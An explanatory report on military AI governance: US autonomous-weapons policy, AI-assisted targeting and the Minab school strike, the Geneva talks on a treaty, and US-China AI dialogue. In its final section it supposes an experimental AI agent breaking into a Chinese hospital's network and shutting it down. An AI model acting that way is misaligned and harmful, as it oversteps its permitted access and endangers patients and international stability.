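The United States has a detailed national policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. When this version was released, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

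The directive works mainly through reviews. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. They check that the weapon can keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or ask for human input if it cannot. Each stage also requires a legal review. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, it needs a new senior review. This rule addresses the updating problem more precisely than Article 36 does, although officials must still decide what counts as substantial. They will have to do so often, because the directive also requires software that engineers can reprogram quickly.

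The directive does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, or for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons. It does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software would therefore probably not need senior review, whether officials classed it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon or as something other than a weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

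The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report. In a letter to Hegseth, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked what safeguards would apply if the new text shortened testing or limited human judgement.

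US targeting doctrine has moved towards more autonomy. In April the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

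Outsiders can't easily tell how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. It has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, recently surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about separate "responsible AI" guidelines from 2021. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but continuous monitoring is how an army would notice that a model had stopped working properly.

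### AI targeting in the wars of 2025 and 2026

The clearest official confirmation of AI's role in targeting comes from the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools help staff sift through data in seconds and that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. He did not name the tools. A command spokesman said the tools screen incoming data first so that analysts can concentrate on verification, according to Jewish World Review's *War games*.

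Press reports go further than these statements. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to assess intelligence and plan strikes within the Maven Smart System, a military platform made by Palantir. According to a Washington Post report summarised by RTVI, the US military used Claude to identify almost a thousand targets on the first day. Neither account shows that software launched an attack without human approval.

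On that first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including about 120 children. Most public information about AI's role comes from a single Bloomberg report, based on unnamed officials familiar with an internal Pentagon investigation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays its main finding that old intelligence, hurried planning and heavy reliance on AI all contributed. The site had once been part of a military compound. A US analyst recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not.

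Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped planners prepare targets in minutes rather than hours, and that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school as a target. It is also unknown whether a slower process without AI would have found the mistake, since the analyst's warning had already been missing from the database for years.

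A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The White House dismissed the report. A simpler argument is that the strike breached the duty to take precautions, because the school operated openly and satellite images had shown the changes for years. The United States could reply that checking every site was not feasible at that pace, although it chose the pace itself.

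There is less evidence about weapons that select their own targets. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of their use on the battlefield. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that an operator has chosen, so that jamming cannot stop them. Under the US definitions, these are semi-autonomous. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, can search for and select targets by itself. The agency was describing an enemy's weapon, and its statement does not establish that the drone chose the target in any particular strike. RTVI reports that Israel uses AI heavily in its operations in Gaza, where the best-known systems recommend targets to people.

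### Is existing law enough?

A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin of Reuters in September 2026 that the United States favours guidelines over a binding treaty because it believes humanitarian law already provides a framework. On this view, the law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and attacks made without feasible checks, and armed forces need practical advice on testing, training and review, which governments can update more easily than a treaty.

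Two other arguments support this position. One is that AI could make attacks more precise, as NSPM-11 suggests, so a ban might rule out the weapon that would kill the fewest civilians. The other is that a treaty would have to define the weapons it bans, and states have not agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* found that people routinely confuse even the more specific categories. A careless definition could cover missile defences that have intercepted incoming fire automatically for decades.

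The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants states to ban those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require human supervisors who can intervene and switch them off.

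The US view that AI does not operate in a legal vacuum is correct, but the existing rules are very general. Two governments could apply Article 57 in good faith to the recogniser in the example above and reach opposite conclusions about how much human checking it needs. Guidance could narrow that disagreement, but only if it was specific and governments kept to it. Directive 3000.09 is specific, yet a single presidential memorandum reopened it. In September, according to the Post report that RTVI summarised, US and Russian diplomats in Geneva secured the removal of requirements for predictable and reliable operation, and for human checks of targets chosen by AI, from a draft text. They may have feared that the text would become the basis for a treaty. Even so, guidelines without those requirements would do little to help armed forces comply with the law.

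The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons partly restates existing law, which already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective. The ban would add a duty to understand a weapon before using it. However, states would still have to agree on how much unpredictability to allow, since no one can fully predict how complex software will behave. The proposed ban on machines that target people would be a bigger change, because combatants are normally lawful targets. It would rule out even a machine that proved better than soldiers at recognising surrender. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent, since its parties adopted it although humanitarian law already restricted how armies could use mines. A simple ban is also easier to apply than a case-by-case test.

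The Red Cross proposal covers autonomous weapons, so it would not have applied to the Minab strike, where by all accounts people approved the target. The best-documented problems of 2026 involve software that gives advice, and for those cases stricter verification rules would probably do more good than a ban on autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch lists accountability among its concerns about autonomous weapons. States remain responsible for what their armed forces do, but individual criminal guilt is harder to establish. A commander who knowingly releases a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians can be guilty of a war crime. A commander who reasonably relies on a well-tested weapon that then fails probably is not, but the same is true of a pilot who makes an honest mistake.

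The difficult cases are those where someone was careless but did not intend to harm civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. AI makes these cases more common by spreading a decision among more people. In the reported account of Minab, an analyst's note never reached the main database, officials cut the staff who might have checked the site, and planners trusted software to catch errors. People committed each of these lapses, but it would be difficult to convict any one of them. States could make responsibility easier to trace by requiring a record of who approved each target, what evidence they saw and how long they spent on it.

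## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Most states want binding rules on autonomous weapons, and diplomats have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014. There is still no treaty, mainly because any state in the talks can block a decision, and the United States and Russia do not want a treaty. In September 2026 the participants agreed on a list of elements for a future instrument, but the list is not binding. In November they set a 2028 deadline for turning the list into an instrument, but did not decide whether that instrument will be binding.

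### The Convention and its consensus rule

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The main text sets general rules, and each protocol (a further treaty that binds only the states that accept it) deals with one kind of weapon. Existing protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

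Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than blinding lasers were, because they already look valuable to the states that would have to give them up. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before armies had used such lasers on any scale. The United States, Russia and China all joined it. But blinding lasers were never very useful to armies, so states lost little by giving them up.

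Under Article 8 of the Convention, a conference adopts new protocols in the same way as states adopted the Convention itself. They did so by consensus, and the parties have kept to that practice, although the text does not mention consensus. The same article lets a majority of the parties, numbering at least 18, call a conference on a new protocol. Supporters of a treaty could therefore probably force a conference, but a single objector could still stop it from adopting anything.

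### From informal talks to an agreed text

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group consists of government delegations, despite its name, and also works by consensus. In 2019 it completed 11 guiding principles. Under these, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and peaceful uses of the technology should not be hampered. The principles are general enough that Russia and Austria could both accept them.

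In its 2023 report, the group went somewhat further and concluded that states should limit the types of targets these systems attack and the duration and scope of their operations. Just Security counts six annual reports with agreed conclusions. None is binding, though they could contribute to a later treaty or customary law.

Later in 2023 the parties told the group to write a "set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what sort of instrument it would be. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the work, held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a single draft. By September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* noted that Britain was not among them.

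Meanwhile, the Convention's ordinary business was breaking down. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, recorded that the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the draft report.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) states that no draft element had consensus until all of them did. Any state could therefore reopen a paragraph that others thought was settled, and its bargaining power grew as the deadline approached.

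According to a UN transcript of the final week, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, so In den Bosch deleted the whole paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing among other things. Switzerland called the resulting draft the minimum it could accept and warned against further cuts. States cut the draft again the next day and adopted it that night.

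### What the September 2026 elements contain

The elements begin in paragraph 25 with a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that he read the test as what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its main function. On that reading, a drone that can choose its own targets would count even if its maker intended people to fly it by remote control most of the time.

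The paragraph also distinguishes targets that people have chosen from those the system finds itself. A drone sent to attack a tank column its operators have identified appears to fall outside the description, but one sent to look for any tank in a valley falls inside it, because the operators have chosen only the type of target and the drone picks the vehicle.

In den Bosch summarised the rest a week later, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, the gathering at which the parties take stock of the Convention every five years. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements:

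- affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons;
- require control and human judgement so that their use complies with the law of armed conflict, and describe how people exercise them;
- set out measures to reduce risk at each stage of a system's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and expected effects;
- include measures on responsibility and accountability.

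The text also has two tiers, prohibiting some systems and regulating the others. But Brazil complained that the final version had weakened the prohibitions and did not clearly restate the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

According to Human Rights Watch, the last round of cuts removed the requirements for predictable and reliable operation, along with references to explainability, traceability, the design and development of weapons, and ethics. It also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Washington had wanted more flexibility, particularly on human judgement.

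Even the mandatory wording that survived may add little to existing law. Before the adoption, Türkiye said it read every "must" as referring to duties a state already has. It added that the passages on control do not require constant direct human control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty. Its statement binds only Türkiye, but other governments could read the text the same way.

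The elements also leave open how to review a weapon after its software changes, a gap described in the previous section. France and the United States disagree about a treaty, but both named this as unfinished work. A technical rule on updates may be easier to agree on than a general rule on human control.

### Where the main powers stand

Brazil supports a treaty and Russia opposes one, but the statements that several other governments made at the September meeting are harder to classify. Press reports tend to divide governments into supporters and opponents.

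Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States asked for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, to clarify how existing law applies. Both praised the Convention, where each has a veto, as the right place for the talks.

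Of France, Germany and Britain, France is the closest to the states that want a treaty and Britain is the furthest from them. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work with others on whatever could win consensus. In October it was also one of 50 states that called human control over the use of force urgent. Germany had signed the 2025 statement in favour of negotiations, but in September it spoke only of "deepening" work on a "meaningful instrument" and did not ask for a binding one. Britain wanted a mandate with broad support and did not mention a treaty.

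China welcomed the elements and asked for a new mandate that all could accept. It says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", according to a French researcher quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* found that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation. Under the consensus rule, China does not have to say whether it would join a treaty as long as Russia and the United States block one.

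### The October vote

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so opponents cannot block a resolution there. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, as The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reported.

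The resolution was stronger than the previous year's, which had only asked states to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots (2025). The weaker resolution got 156 votes. It was the first of these resolutions that the United States opposed, after supporting the previous two, according to Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*.

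The resolution is not binding, and a government can vote for negotiations without committing itself to their outcome, so the 163 votes in favour do not show that 163 governments are ready to sign a treaty. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the Convention. By November, Reuters reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time. Seventy is a majority of the Convention's 128 parties but fewer than the 86 needed for two thirds. A hundred parties would exceed two thirds, but the Convention does not allow a vote.

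### The November Review Conference

When the parties met in Geneva on 16 November, they had two competing proposals. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Campaigners and the Red Cross wanted the work finished within a year.

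Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency cited in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Excélsior had reported before the meeting that Russia wanted to keep the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Rauf said that states never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and held the whole week's talks informally. They also did not review how parties were carrying out the existing protocols, a main purpose of such a conference.

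On the morning of 21 November, after negotiating through the last night, the parties agreed that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Rauf said that Russia also insisted on dropping the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The group will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

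Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold further talks a "significant achievement". She admitted that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open", Anews reported. Stop Killer Robots called the agreement a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

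Nakamitsu has a point about the procedure. The new mandate is to produce an instrument rather than only elements of one, and its deadline is three years earlier than the American proposal implied. The campaigners' view is a better guide to what the instrument will probably look like. Russia and the United States made no concessions on whether it would be legally binding, and each can block any text in 2028. Unless one of them changes its position, the most likely result is a non-binding document or none.

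More support for a treaty may not change this. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026), a study of bargaining in these talks, found that several great powers consistently oppose new rules and that weaker states respond by forming coalitions. Under a consensus rule, negotiators are supposed to make concessions until their positions converge, but the study found that the great powers' opposition and the coalitions together hinder this. Positions can still converge, as they did in the September text, though largely through deletions.

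Some participants see options between a treaty and no agreement. Switzerland said it was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, written by a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute researcher for Transformer, makes a similar argument and notes that governments are also weighing political commitments and continued dialogue. A mixed package could put technical guidance into a document that states can update easily and keep a treaty for a few prohibitions, but it would not overcome the objection to those prohibitions.

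### Leaving the consensus forum

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it in another forum. States have done this four times since the 1990s, in cases where a few governments blocked stronger rules or were certain to block them.

| Treaty | How supporters avoided the veto | Major states outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Canada started separate talks after the Convention only restricted mines | United States, Russia, China, India |
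| Cluster munitions (2008) | Norway started separate talks after the Convention's parties failed to agree on negotiations | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms trade (2013) | The General Assembly adopted the text by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus | United States (signed, never ratified), Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons (2017) | The General Assembly called a conference that could vote | All nine nuclear-armed states |

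The landmine talks show what supporters of a treaty gain and lose by leaving a consensus forum. Delegates met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part but wanted changes, including an exception for mines in Korea. The other states refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals and stayed out of the treaty. Under consensus rules, the other states would have had to accept the exception or go without a treaty.

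Supporters of strong rules can also use the veto. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol to the Convention that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it, mostly because it would have given legal cover to newer ones, which many of those states had already banned. If the expert group produces a weak instrument on autonomous weapons in 2028, governments that want a treaty could block it too.

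Campaigners now suggest taking the matter to the General Assembly, and the most direct precedent is the arms trade treaty. Diplomats had already finished that text when three states blocked it, so the Assembly only had to vote. There is no finished treaty text on autonomous weapons, so the Assembly would have to organise negotiations first, although delegates could start from the September elements and the longer drafts before them.

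South Africa wants a treaty and asked for a negotiating mandate in September, but it warned against moving the talks because splitting them among several forums could deepen divisions. India and South Korea also opposed parallel processes. Rauf expects the decision on whether to move the talks to depend on what the expert group achieves by 2028 and whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to act. The drawback of waiting is that more armies will have bought these weapons by then.

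### Does a treaty without the main producers change anything?

Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. The landmine treaty is the best test of this claim because it has been in force since 1999 and several of the largest landmine producers never joined.

For about 25 years, the Mine Ban Treaty seemed to work better than Singapore's argument would predict. Its parties destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and open trade in them almost stopped. The United States stayed outside the treaty but used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Part of this happened because some wars ended, donors paid for clearance, and the US military had other weapons that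 did the same job.

Russia, which had never joined the mine ban treaty, laid mines across large parts of Ukraine after its full-scale invasion in 2022. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use against them. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Instead, it announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

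More than 150 states remain in the landmine treaty, so it has not collapsed. But the states that left are those most likely to need mines. Many members found the ban easy to keep, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they would behave under threat.

The other three treaties have had mixed results. Textron, then the last US maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, partly because political opposition made export approvals hard to get. But the United States began sending cluster munitions from its stockpiles to Ukraine in 2023, and both Russia and Ukraine have used them in the war. Some large exporters joined the arms trade treaty, including France, Germany, Britain and, in 2020, China. No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty.

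Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban than mines. A drone that can find its own target is more useful when there is jamming, and states near Russia would feel the same pressure that drove them out of the landmine treaty. Stigma would also be less effective, because journalists can photograph a mine and often identify its maker, but the wreck of a drone may not reveal whether a person or its software chose the target. A state outside the treaty could therefore deny using the banned weapons, and a party to it could cheat.

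A narrower treaty could reduce the first problem. If states followed the Red Cross proposal and banned machines that target people while allowing limited use against military vehicles, Poland or Finland could keep the drones they would most want against an armoured attack. They would have less reason to leave than they had with the 1997 treaty, which banned mines outright. Such a treaty might also affect companies in countries that stayed out, since they would need versions that met its rules to sell to its parties.

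## What have states promised on military AI and AI incidents outside treaties?

While talks on autonomous weapons dragged on in Geneva, governments made political promises about military AI elsewhere. Most of these are soft law, and the newest exists only as a minister's spoken account. The most important involve the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but by early December neither appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

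### Why governments make promises they can drop

A political promise can take effect on the day leaders announce it, because no parliament has to ratify it. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and take others off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty.

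But neither side had inspectors to check the withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its share. When a government breaks a promise like this, other governments can protest or stop keeping their own promises, but they have no legal claim against it. A new government can also abandon the promise without giving notice.

Non-binding principles on military AI appeal to states partly because they are easy to leave, and a defence ministry does not know which systems it will want in five years. For the same reason, endorsing them is weaker evidence of what a government intends to do than ratifying a treaty would be.

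### The summits on responsible military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Fifty-seven states, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. They made only modest commitments, agreeing that armed forces should use AI in line with international law and that people should remain responsible for decisions. They were also invited to write national strategies.

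The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action". About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed it. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text. The Hague call to action is the only summit text that China has supported, although some later news reports treat China as absent from both.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the declaration. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. According to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, the declaration contains 20 principles, which cover human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. States would also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only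 "where consistent with national security".

Support may have fallen because the texts became more specific. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Politics may also explain the drop. The United States had changed presidents since Seoul, and delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell how much each factor mattered.

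In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every government would be safer if all showed restraint, but each fears falling behind if it alone does. The 20 principles do not remove that fear, because nobody checks whether states follow them. The principle on sharing information would do most to reduce it, but it is the one with the national security exception.

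### The American declaration and the General Assembly

The United States used the Hague summit to announce a text of its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its final version, from November 2023, lists ten measures. Among other things, endorsing states should:

- carry out legal reviews of military AI;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons;
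- train staff to understand a system's limits and not to trust its output too readily;
- test systems throughout their working life;
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so following it required little change from the United States. It probably mattered more to smaller states that had no policy and could use it as a template. The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that item before the final version.

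By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The State Department still had the text on its website in August 2026, but the number of endorsers listed there had not changed since 2024. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration or done much to promote it.

The Netherlands and South Korea also raised military AI at the UN General Assembly, where states that had skipped the summits could take part. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject, in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It passed with 159 votes in favour and only Russia and North Korea against. A follow-up resolution in 2025 set up informal discussions in Geneva.

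A separate resolution in 2025 dealt with the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. The United States opposed it even though it already had a policy of keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. A government can evidently have a policy and still object when other states try to make it an international expectation.

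### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The two sides did not meet again in that format.

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already committed the United States to this, but China had not said so publicly before. The promise covers only the decision itself, not software that detects missile launches or advises leaders, which the item dropped from the American declaration would have covered. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm from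 an AI warning system, neither country would have broken the promise.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of government talks on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. The ministry spoke broadly of promoting the development and governance of AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave a more specific aim of agreeing on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington presented the summit as a whole as a set of deals while Beijing presented it as a doctrine, and that they meant different things by stability.

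Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced more specific commitments. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their published texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese government "in" November. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI in general, while the Chinese government kept "AI".

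The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of his talk with Xi. The disagreement is minor, but the two governments' public accounts differ even on what they had agreed to call the technology.

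The two leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to the Chinese account of their talks, he also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

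Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, also head the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said they had held a first session during trade consultations on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Some reports called the November talks the first, but the White House's phrase "next exchange" fits the Chinese account better.

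Because trade officials lead the dialogue, it has direct access to both presidents but is also exposed to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce is due for renewal on 10 January. Either government could easily show its anger over chips by postponing a meeting on AI incidents, since the same officials handle both issues.

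### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the time of a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

Bessent described the agreement in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should be launched without a person involved. Taken literally, the first version would rule out ship defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically, which neither navy is likely to give up. The second would require almost nothing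 new, because people already order major operations. A general could send out a thousand drones that choose their own targets and still comply, since a person launched the attack.

Even the broad version would not have prevented the Minab school strike, because people reportedly approved it. The word "involved" could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who clicks through a list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also said China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries.

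The published Chinese version also differs. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the United States had not published its own account by the following day.

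| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | In writing: people keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | In writing: the same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent, orally: talks on best practices and on keeping advanced models from non-state groups | Foreign ministry: the leaders agreed to start government talks on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | In writing: a dialogue and an incident channel | In writing: a dialogue and an incident channel |
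| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, orally: people involved in military decisions | In writing: more cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control |

A spoken statement can sometimes bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its officials' public statements, including one in a television interview, that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the Court looked for a clear intention to be bound, and Bessent's description is too vague to show one. A treasury secretary also does not normally make commitments about military operations. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore almost certainly not legally binding. It is also weaker than the Lima statement as a political promise, because only one side has described it.

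### What a working incident channel needs

Suppose an experimental AI agent at an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts it down. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States but not know whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack by the US government. A quick warning could help them recognize it as an accident and stop it. They would be much less likely to believe a warning that arrived only after China had accused the United States.

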